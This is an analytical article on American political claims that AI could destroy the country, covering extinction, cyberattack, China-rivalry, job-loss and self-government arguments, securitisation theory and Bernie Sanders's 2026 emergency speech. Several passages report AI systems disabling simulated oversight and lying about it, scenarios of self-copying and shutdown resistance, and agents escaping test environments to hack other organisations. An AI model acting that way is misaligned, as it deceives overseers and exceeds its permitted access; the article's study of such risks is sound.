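# Claims that AI could destroy America, and the politics of treating AI as an emergency

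## What people mean when they say AI could destroy America

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do work that would otherwise take human thought. American politicians now argue mostly about general-purpose AI, such as the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since 2023, researchers, company leaders and a growing number of politicians have warned that such systems could destroy the United States or all of humanity. These warnings come from both the left and the right. In September 2026, the democratic socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a champion of Donald Trump's movement, were both due to speak at a Washington conference for "pro-human" AI, as Wagner and Vigdor reported in *From Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, US political figures sound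 alarms*. The day before the conference, President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

People who say "AI could destroy America" mean at least five different things. Some mean that AI could kill everyone, including Americans. Others mean that attackers could use AI to cripple the country, that China could win the contest over AI and dominate the United States, or that lost jobs and concentrated wealth could break American society. Still others mean that the country could survive but its citizens would stop governing it.

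Several of these surfaced on 16 April 2026, when two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a public, livestreamed roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The Republican chairmen, Eric Burlison of Missouri and William Timmons of South Carolina, wanted to hear how AI could "promote American dominance", as they put it in *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026). Other members were worried, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report that Representative Dave Min's office republished. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for what AI would do to people in its districts. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would pass sensible safeguards, and pictured the house on fire in ten years.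 Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

"I don't think it's going to kill us," replied Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. He then urged the government to fund safety research seriously. His reply answers Crane if Crane meant extinction, but it doesn't address Min's fear of unrest. Crane may also have had hacking in mind, since many members were worried about Mythos, a model that its maker, Anthropic, had restricted to select customers because it appeared able to break into banks and government agencies.

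### The terms

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. The communication scholar Robert Entman, the usual academic source, described framing in *Framing* (1993) as selecting parts of reality and making them more salient, and counted moral judgement among a frame's functions. He illustrated its power with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the options by lives saved, 72 percent chose the programme that would certainly save 200 people. When they described the options by deaths, 22 percent chose that same programme, now presented as one under which 400 people would certainly die. Entman added that frames also work by leaving things out. Identifying the frame around a claim about AI doesn't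 show whether the claim is true.

Existential risk has a narrower meaning than politicians tend to give it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea, defined it in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable, meaning that the victims can recover, or terminal, meaning that they cannot). A national recession is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal, so neither counts as existential, which requires a risk to be both global and terminal. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) suggested that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better term because "existential risk" is jargon. That advice is still useful, since the office of Senator Chris Murphy has used "existential"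 for threats to the economy.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's threshold for existential risk is needlessly high and relegates mass suffering to a lesser category. The objection has some force here, because a disaster that killed most Americans but spared most of the world would not qualify as existential. A separate term is useful for that kind of loss. A national-survival claim is a claim that AI, or losing the lead in AI, could end the United States as a functioning or independent country.

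Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human ability in nearly every field. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes, though official definitions differ in severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, applies the term only to systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a less severe definition, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

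### That AI kills everyone

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan in 2026, made this claim bluntly when he argued that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave a specific deadline, but his evidence was second-hand, since it consisted of the builders' beliefs. Common Dreams reported that he now backed a pause in development.

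Those builders had signed a similar statement three years earlier. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also says that the center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, counted more than 300 signatories on the day of publication.

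The signatories called for extinction risk to be treated as a global priority and did not mention America. Their sentence also gave no date, probability, policy or explanation of how extinction would happen, which may be why company chiefs could sign it. A letter in March 2023, with Elon Musk among more than 1,000 signatories, had asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Hinton had declined to sign that letter because he expected China to carry on regardless. Critics of the May statement replied, as Bove also reported, that talk of future extinction drew attention away from misinformation and bias, which were already doing harm.

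Axios described the usual scenarios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, after Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic had spread widely in September 2026. In one, a powerful system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, then develops weapons or attacks the infrastructure people depend on. In another, AI helps to build better AI so quickly that humans no longer understand the result. The system need not be malicious. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

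Nobody could study human extinction after it happened, so evidence about the risk has to come from the steps that could lead to it. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: a system must have the necessary capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it can do damage. Laboratory research addresses the first two conditions. In one set of tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues concluded from research published before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas.

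A more recent review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), graded 19 such studies on whether each test measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of the ability in question, and carried over to the real world. None scored high on carrying over to the real world. The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the direction and quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the September conference, so the verdict's restraint is notable. They also point out that no responsible laboratory could run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, a difficulty that better studies may not remove. One would therefore expect weak evidence whether the danger is large or small.

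That review covers only models from mid-2025 or earlier. In July 2026, as Wagner and Vigdor reported, AI agents operated by OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked into the database of another technology firm, Hugging Face. This happened outside the laboratory and showed two of the many steps that an extinction would require.

### That attackers cripple the country

In this scenario, people stay in control of the AI, which need not be superintelligent, and some of them use it to do harm. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could bring dangers as extreme as large-scale biological attacks in as little as a couple of years, and called this "a grave threat to national security", according to WKBN's *Senate committee searches for first-ever AI regulations*. Someone uses a model to get knowledge that once took years of training,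 builds a pathogen or finds a flaw in the software that runs a bank or a power grid, and attacks faster than defenders can respond.

The couple of years in Amodei's warning ended in mid-2025 without an attack on that scale. His warning holds up better as a prediction that models would become capable of helping with such an attack than as a prediction of the attack itself. Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remained hard to judge how much the need for materials still held attackers back.

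Researchers can test this claim more directly than the extinction claim, by comparing novices with and without a model's help, and investigators can trace real intrusions. In one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. This evidence concerns what attackers can do. Whether the country would collapse also depends on hospitals, backup systems and how fast defenders repair things with their own AI, so tests of models cannot settle it.

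### That China wins

Burlison made the China claim in his opening remarks at the April roundtable, which the committee published as *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). China announced in 2017 that it meant to be the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Burlison argued that Chinese models are spreading into telecommunications networks, financial systems and the governments of developing countries, often because anyone can download them free. He said the country that dominates AI will largely write the rules for everyone else "for generations to come", and that if China did, the United States would end up importing the technology on other people's terms.

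Taken literally, this describes a loss of wealth and influence. Plenty of countries import technology on terms that others set and remain independent. It becomes a claim about national survival only if the speaker adds that an AI lead would bring a decisive military advantage and that Beijing would use it to coerce the United States. Burlison said the leading nations would gain significant military advantages, but he did not say that those advantages would be decisive or that Beijing would use them for coercion. Counts of chips, comparisons of models and records of who adopts whose systems can show who is ahead. Judging how much a lead would matter in a confrontation requires military and intelligence analysis, for which there is much less public evidence.

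### That lost work and concentrated wealth break society

In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published by his Senate office, Sanders cited his own report's finding that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade, including those of 47 percent of truck drivers and 64 percent of accountants. The political half of the argument is that the gains go to a few owners. In *‘Slow this thing down’*, also from Sanders's office, the California Democrat Ro Khanna warns of "oligarchic capture and dominance" of the new wealth. Min's revolution would be the final result of these job losses and this concentration of wealth.

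Researchers can test the first link with employment records, and the results so far are mixed. Bengio and colleagues classify about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies as "exposed", which means that AI could perform or assist with some of the tasks, not that the jobs will disappear. Studies in Denmark and the United States had found no effect on overall employment by the end of 2025. Other studies found that employment fell among young workers in the most exposed occupations but held steady among their older colleagues. On one online platform, writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. This is evidence of harm to some groups of workers, but there is none yet of a 100-million-job collapse. Even that collapse would not necessarily break the country, because much would depend on what government did for the people who lost their work.

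Optimists point to the same mechanism. In ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), Atkinson calculated that productivity growth one percentage point a year above the baseline would make the American economy 22 percent larger by 2045. Sanders and Atkinson disagree about whether more output per worker would make workers richer or reduce the number of workers.

### That Americans stop governing themselves

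The fullest statement of this claim comes from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. At the 2023 hearing where Amodei spoke of biological attacks, Hawley called control of AI by a handful of companies "the true nightmare". In September 2025 he warned of a new caste system, as UnHerd (2025) reported. In June 2026 he published *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* in First Things, a religious and conservative magazine. It closely follows a speech he had given that month. His staff advertised the speech in *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026) as a warning about dangers that "threaten to unravel the very fabric of this nation".

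Hawley dates the birth of America to 1630, when the Puritans aboard the *Arbella* made a covenant to live as free people under God's laws. He takes from their leader, John Winthrop, a distinction between two kinds of liberty, the freedom to do what is good and just, and licence, which is the freedom of the strong to take what they can. In his account, America at its best has chosen the first over the second, as it did with the Homestead Act, which gave public land to anyone willing to work it, and the eight-hour day. Hawley writes that AI is "not inherently evil", but that left to itself it will gather vast power into very few hands, and "that is the dissolution of the covenant".

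Hawley sees three kinds of damage. The first is that AI replaces workers, and he argues that a monthly government payment cannot make up for this because work gives people dignity as well as wages. The second is that data centres take power and water from towns that had little say. The third is that chatbots reach children at home, and he recounts the deaths by suicide of two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. He connects all three to the question "Who decides?" and compares today's technology executives to the progressive thinkers of a century ago who wanted experts to run the economy. In his words, "A country governed by oligarchs is not a republic." His remedies include a ban on AI in jobs that he thinks only humans should do, a rule that data centres bring their own power, and the GUARD Act, a child-protection bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee had passed 22 to 0.

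The essay performs all of Entman's framing functions. It identifies a problem (the broken covenant) and a cause (the "barons of big tech", with both parties as accomplices), makes a moral judgement and proposes a set of remedies. It also frames by omission, since the words "China", "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it.

Much of the essay's evidence belongs to other arguments. Exposure figures bear on employment, electricity prices on utility policy, and the two deaths on product safety. Hawley connects them to the fate of the republic through a premise he stated more plainly in an interview, Compact's *We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*. He holds that nobody can be a free citizen without personal independence, and that independence depends on paid, meaningful work. This is an old idea in political thought, and a contestable one, since retired people and full-time parents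 are citizens too. The essay offers little evidence that could test parts of it, such as whether people who lose work withdraw from politics, or how often AI companies get the laws they want. Its best example of politics in action counts against its argument. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every incumbent on the ballot a week after the city council approved a $6 billion data centre. Hawley takes this as the covenant asserting itself, and it does look like self-government working, though the vote came too late to prevent the approval.

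He gives no date either. He says the decisions must come "soon", but a covenant can weaken over decades. His account also doesn't require AI to escape its makers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that control is relative, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. In his case, a company may fully control its systems while the people of Festus have no control over them.

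### The claims side by side

| Claim | Speaker | At stake | Chain of events | How soon | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Abdul El-Sayed | All human life | Companies build superintelligence and lose control of it | By the end of the decade | Tests of deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown; real escapes |
| Attackers cripple the country | Dario Amodei | Lives, infrastructure | AI gives attackers expert skill; defences fail | "A couple of years" from 2023 | Trials with novices; forensic records of attacks; studies of recovery |
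| China wins | Eric Burlison | Power, perhaps independence | China leads, spreads its models and sets the rules | China's own target is 2030 | Measures of chips, models and adoption; military analysis |
| Society breaks | Bernie Sanders | Livelihoods, social peace | AI replaces workers; owners keep the gains | Within a decade | Data on jobs, wages and wealth; signs of unrest |
| Self-government ends | Josh Hawley | The republic's character | Citizens lose independence; a few firms decide | No date | Records of lobbying, lawmaking and political participation |

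These claims fall in different squares of Bostrom's grid. Extinction is global and terminal. An economic collapse, however terrible, is local and endurable, because a country can lose its prosperity and still have its territory, its elections and a chance to recover. Hawley's fear fits the grid badly, because what he values could be lost even if the population and the economy both survived.

Extinction would also threaten every country, not just America. That gives the American and Chinese governments at least one interest in common, and no act of Congress could prevent it if the fatal system came from somewhere else. The China claim treats the Chinese government as the threat, so the two claims lead to conflicting remedies. Burlison told the roundtable that regulation only slows American companies down while their rivals sprint ahead, whereas El-Sayed wants those companies to stop. Someone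 persuaded only that "AI could destroy America" has no way of choosing between these remedies.

Speakers also use evidence for one claim to support another. A model that can hack a bank is direct evidence for the attack claim, but at the roundtable the news about Mythos was the background to a question about "our own destruction". Sanders's Senate speech of 2 December 2026 moved between lost jobs, recent outages and the end of the human race, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Some of this is legitimate, because hacking skill would help both a criminal and a system trying to escape. Uuk and colleagues also note that research on persuasion and self-copying helps in studying both dangers. But evidence that supports a step common to both claims does not establish the rest of either, and job losses do not make extinction more likely.

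Dismissals of one fear get applied to others in the same way. ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) points out that people often greet a technological breakthrough with claims that humanity has acquired a power beyond its control. That is a reasonable, though not decisive, reason to be wary of extinction warnings, but it has no bearing on whether a truck driver in Missouri will have work in ten years.

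## How a risk is turned into an emergency

A danger can be very large without becoming an emergency. Heart disease kills more Americans than anything else, and Congress deals with it through ordinary budgets and hearings. A danger becomes an emergency only if someone persuades other people that ordinary procedure is too slow. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this process in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) and called it securitisation.

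A speaker first names a threat and says whose survival is at stake, which may be that of a state, a language, an economy or the human race. The speaker then argues that delay would be fatal, because there will be no second chance once the threat arrives, and asks for exceptional measures that people would reject in normal times, such as emergency powers, secrecy or a ban. This attempt is called a "securitising move", and it succeeds only if an audience accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American warnings that Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. The warnings may fail, because European firms and officials can weigh them against their own good experience with the hardware.

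Securitisation theory, as Guo and Zhang (2026) summarise it in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, holds that security is a status people create by successfully framing something as an existential threat. The threat itself may be real or invented. Suppose two astronomers warn Congress about an asteroid, one with good data and one with forged data. Both go through the same steps, and both may succeed. The theory describes how such claims work but doesn't show which astronomer is right, so calling a warning about AI "securitisation" does not rebut the warning.

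Critics have found several gaps in the theory. Thierry Balzacq argued in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) that it needed a fuller account of the audience and the circumstances in which people listen. Lene Hansen (2000) pointed out that a theory built on speech misses people who cannot safely speak, such as women in Pakistan who faced honour killings. Guo and Zhang object that scholars often explain how a threat reaches the agenda but neglect what governments do with it afterwards. Many scholars in this tradition distrust emergencies because they cut debate short, but some threats require speed, which creates a moral problem. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd argued that securitisation can be just, provided that the threat is real and other conditions are met, which would mean that judging an emergency claim requires checking its evidence.

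### Sanders's speech of 2 December 2026

Bernie Sanders's Senate speech calling AI a "national emergency" is a good case to check because it contains every step and a lot of evidence. NDTV Profit reproduced the text he posted on X.

| Step | In Sanders's speech |
|---|---|
| Name a threat | AI threatens jobs, privacy, children and democracy, and "could escape human control" |
| Say whose survival is at stake | "the very existence of humanity" |
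| Say that delay is fatal | "we should act NOW to prevent a catastrophe for humanity" |
| Ask for exceptional measures | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Win the audience | Polls, local votes and the midterms; "Congress must start listening to the American people" |

The measures are mild by the standards of the theory. Sanders asked Congress to pass a law, which is ordinary procedure, though the law would be drastic and he wanted it quickly. In the legal sense, a national emergency is something a president declares to use special powers. The text of the speech is addressed to Congress. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* presented it as a call on Donald Trump to act, but the "Mr. President" in the spoken version is how senators address whoever is presiding over the chamber.

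Sanders had two audiences, Congress and the public. He told Congress, which would have to grant the measures, that the public had already accepted the need for them. That is partly true, but more people accepted the threat than the remedy. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a September Politico survey, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could wipe out human society. Only 48 percent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models, while 31 percent wanted it to continue.

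### The November outages

Sanders reminded senators of recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and of an outage at the National Security Agency. He then said experts worried that events so far "could be just the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, healthcare, water, electricity and other systems.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, covered the same events. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November 2026, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing over the summer. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. The next day an internal update disrupted some Apple services,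 and an NSA network for classified messages went down. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its outage.

At least one of the disruptions was indirectly linked to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. The agency itself had cited scheduled routine maintenance. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who has pressed the administration to take AI more seriously, concluded that the disruptions were probably side effects of attempts to make systems safer.

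That is a real problem with AI, and it may grow. Raj Rajarajan, a cybersecurity researcher interviewed by the Associated Press, expected more such incidents as AI adoption accelerates, because much of today's infrastructure was not designed for the demands of large AI services. Sanders therefore had some expert support for worrying about further outages, but a server that fails to restart after a repair is poor evidence that AI is escaping human control.

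Others interpreted the same week's outages differently. Representative Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, connected them with the administration's cuts to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez* (2026). The Nation's *The Week That Was* (2026) treated them as an infrastructure crisis, alongside bridges and water pipes. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* blamed ageing systems without enough backup, while worried shoppers bought up generators, water and batteries. Neither the alarm nor Trump's response, "It's life", explained the outages. Ageing equipment fits the aviation failure best, since officials said network traffic had overwhelmed old hardware.

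Sanders could have used better examples. Someone really did break into an unclassified CIA system that month, and hackers planted malicious code on websites belonging to 178 organisations, though neither report attributed the attack to AI. He did cite two foreign leaders. By his account, the British prime minister had reported a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the Australian prime minister had revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system. An intrusion by an AI agent, like the one at Hugging Face in July, belonged at the centre of this part of his argument because it bears directly on whether people can control these systems.

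### The votes, the polls and the experts

Sanders said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to limit or suspend the construction of data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The total is uncertain, but the industry clearly lost almost everywhere.

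His figure of 70 percent opposition to local data centres is also accurate. It matches the Gallup survey reported in Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), which found 48 percent strongly opposed. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports figures of 69 and 75 percent from two other pollsters. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people claim to know much about data centres, so some of these opinions may be loosely held.

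The claim that 81 percent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI is shakier. Sanders did not name the poll, and similar questions have produced lower numbers. RetailWire's *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov’t Aren’t Doing Enough on AI Standards* reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent said government does too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* puts the figure at 65 percent. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 54 percent of registered voters said Congress was not taking the risks seriously enough. The polls worded their questions differently, so none of them refutes the 81 percent figure, but they all suggest a smaller majority.

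The larger difficulty is that the local votes Sanders called "an unmistakable message" were about data centres. A person who votes against a data centre because of water use or electricity bills has not voted for a ban on superintelligence.

When he discussed extinction, he said, "I am not an expert," and then quoted ten named researchers and executives, plus a statement by more than 1,000 scientists at AI companies. Most of the ten work or have worked for the companies that build these systems, so they know the technology well, but he quoted no researcher who disagreed. He also cited no survey for his claim that "most scientists" think AI could surpass humans in the very near future.

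The people quoted also give very different time frames. Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction covers a few decades. Elon Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic spoke of the next few years. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, saw a "meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months if AI stays on its fastest trajectory. Whether delay is fatal depends on which time frame is right. A bill that takes two years to pass could come too late if Christiano is right, but a danger twenty years off would leave time for hearings and several attempts at a law.

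Sanders went beyond his source when he said Anthropic was delaying its latest model "because of its fears that it will escape human control". According to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, the company was delaying the training of its next model while it strengthened safety measures. In his announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei said the company would delay for at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had not yet begun the model's main training, so the delay was a precaution.

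### What is left of the argument

The main argument does not depend on the outages, the 81 percent, the claim about "most scientists" or the stretched account of Anthropic's motives. Several leading figures in the field say that people could lose control of advanced AI and that this could kill everyone. No federal law requires companies to guard against it. Sanders exaggerated a little when he said that AI was being developed "without even the most basic safeguards", since six leading companies had agreed that autumn to voluntary principles that include independent auditors. But Reuters noted that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

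The weak items mostly supported the claim of an emergency, by suggesting that the breakdown had begun and that the public had already demanded this remedy. Without them, Sanders still has a good case that Congress should examine the risk and consider binding rules, but a weaker case that there is no time to do so carefully. The laboratory evidence discussed earlier, which Uuk and colleagues graded "weakly plausible", doesn't show how soon Congress must act either.

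Sanders made two comparisons, saying that the authorities would investigate a company whose toy killed children and shut down a restaurant whose food made people sick. In both cases the authorities act after the harm, but nobody could respond to extinction. A better comparison would be with products such as medicines, which must pass a safety test before anyone may sell them.

### "Safe than sorry"

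Near the end, Sanders granted that his critics might be right, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." This is a precautionary argument, which holds that when a harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, it makes sense to act before there is proof. Governments accepted a version of this at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where they agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

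"Cost-effective" is the condition missing from Sanders's version. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a pause, *q* the probability with one, *L* the loss if catastrophe happens and *C* everything the pause would cost. The pause is worth it if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Sanders talked about *p* and *L*, but the case for his remedy depends just as much on *q*. If a pause cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, it would prevent 80 million deaths on average in a world of 8 billion people, which would justify enormous sacrifices. If it allowed less careful developers to take the lead and raised the risk to 11 percent, it would cause 80 million deaths on average. Someone can therefore take the danger as seriously as Sanders does and still oppose his remedy.

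People who want to keep developing AI in case China wins are also making a precautionary argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that if precaution means avoiding every action that might lead to disaster, it rules out every option, including doing nothing.

The irreversibility of extinction does strengthen Sanders's case, since Congress could lift a pause that turned out to be unnecessary. But this supports a temporary pause better than a ban on superintelligence, which he wants to be permanent, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A permanent ban would also give up more of the benefits he expects from AI in healthcare and science.

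Talk of emergency can make people overlook the options between banning AI and trusting the companies. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text that predicts human extinction, a manifesto for unrestrained technology and a statement by researchers concerned with present harms. They argue that such narratives make the future look predetermined and so narrow the policies that people consider. This effect is plausible but unmeasured, because they examined only one text from each camp and did not trace whether any of them influenced a law.

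### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who want AI treated as an emergency often compare it with nuclear weapons, as the 2023 extinction statement did when it listed AI beside nuclear war. The comparison relies on the audience's existing fear that nuclear weapons can destroy a country.

The nuclear analogy can also be more useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that the analogy gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, examples of failure to avoid, and precedents for bold proposals. A sense of crisis can make radical measures possible for a while. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, an idea that would have sounded absurd a few years before.

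The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed after the Soviet Union rejected it. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The physicist Leó Szilárd's warnings are another awkward precedent for people who sound alarms. He saw the danger before the bomb existed and urged colleagues to keep their research secret, with limited or ambiguous success. He also helped draft the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb and helped start the American bomb programme.

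Nuclear regulation is a better model for Sanders than the regulation of toys and restaurants. Under a principle called affirmative safety, an operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to meet the same standard. But while nuclear engineers can calculate many of the ways a reactor might fail, AI developers do not yet have comparable methods for a system that might deceive them.

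The analogy fails in other ways too. A nuclear weapon is a single kind of military device, while AI is a general technology that hospitals and banks also use. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Some researchers therefore propose controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, though chips give off no radiation, and controlling them cannot stop anyone from running a model that has already leaked. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. The world had also seen what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima. No comparable event has created agreement about AI, so speakers like Sanders have to persuade their audience with forecasts.

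Deterrence carries over from nuclear weapons to AI only in part. It can work between governments that want to survive, so it is relevant to the fear that China wins. It is much less clear what would deter an AI system that had escaped human control, because such a system, unlike a bomb, could have aims of its own.

Hatz concludes that the analogy is valuable despite these differences. Her method made that conclusion somewhat more likely, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. But her more modest point, that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, is convincing.

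### What governments do with the alarm

Guo and Zhang studied what happens once AI is on the security agenda. They collected official texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They do not say how many documents they used. They turned each of the three sets into a network of words, linking terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. They then examined which terms had the most connections and which words tended to appear near "safety".

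The score for two words, *x* and *y*, compares how often they appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

log₂[*P*(*x*,*y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] ÷ −log₂ *P*(*x*,*y*).

A score of 0 means the words have no association, and 1 means they always appear together. In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health", at 0.52, and the network centred on "high risk" and on the procedures for certifying products. In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness", at 0.38, and the influential terms were for areas such as education, employment and finance. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe treats AI as a product to certify, America as a system to optimise and China as infrastructure to keep stable.

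The American result is fragile because the two closest words, "robustness" and "reliability", each seem to appear only once in the American texts. As the 15-word window slides through a text, a single use of a word falls into 15 windows, and the study's own table puts each of these words in exactly 15. The European link is much stronger, since "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". Part of the American material also no longer describes American policy, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

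The study suggests that a successful alarm about AI tends to be followed by ordinary administrative measures. The three networks centre on certificates, sector-by-sector rules and the labelling of content, and none centres on emergency powers. However, laws and official plans would naturally look more orderly than a Senate speech, and Guo and Zhang did not test whether alarmed speeches had led to any of these rules.

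They also argue that the three governments regulate such different things that technical adjustments cannot bring their rules into line. Patterns in word use are weak evidence for that. Governments can use "safety" in different senses and still agree on a particular danger, as Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

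## How a probability estimate became a national alarm in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". After Coxon resigned, his Anthropic colleague Samuel Marks, whom Sanders quoted in December, also spoke up.

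Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), soon replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills everyone. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

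Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views that week, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that it had passed 150 million by 10 September. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that read it.

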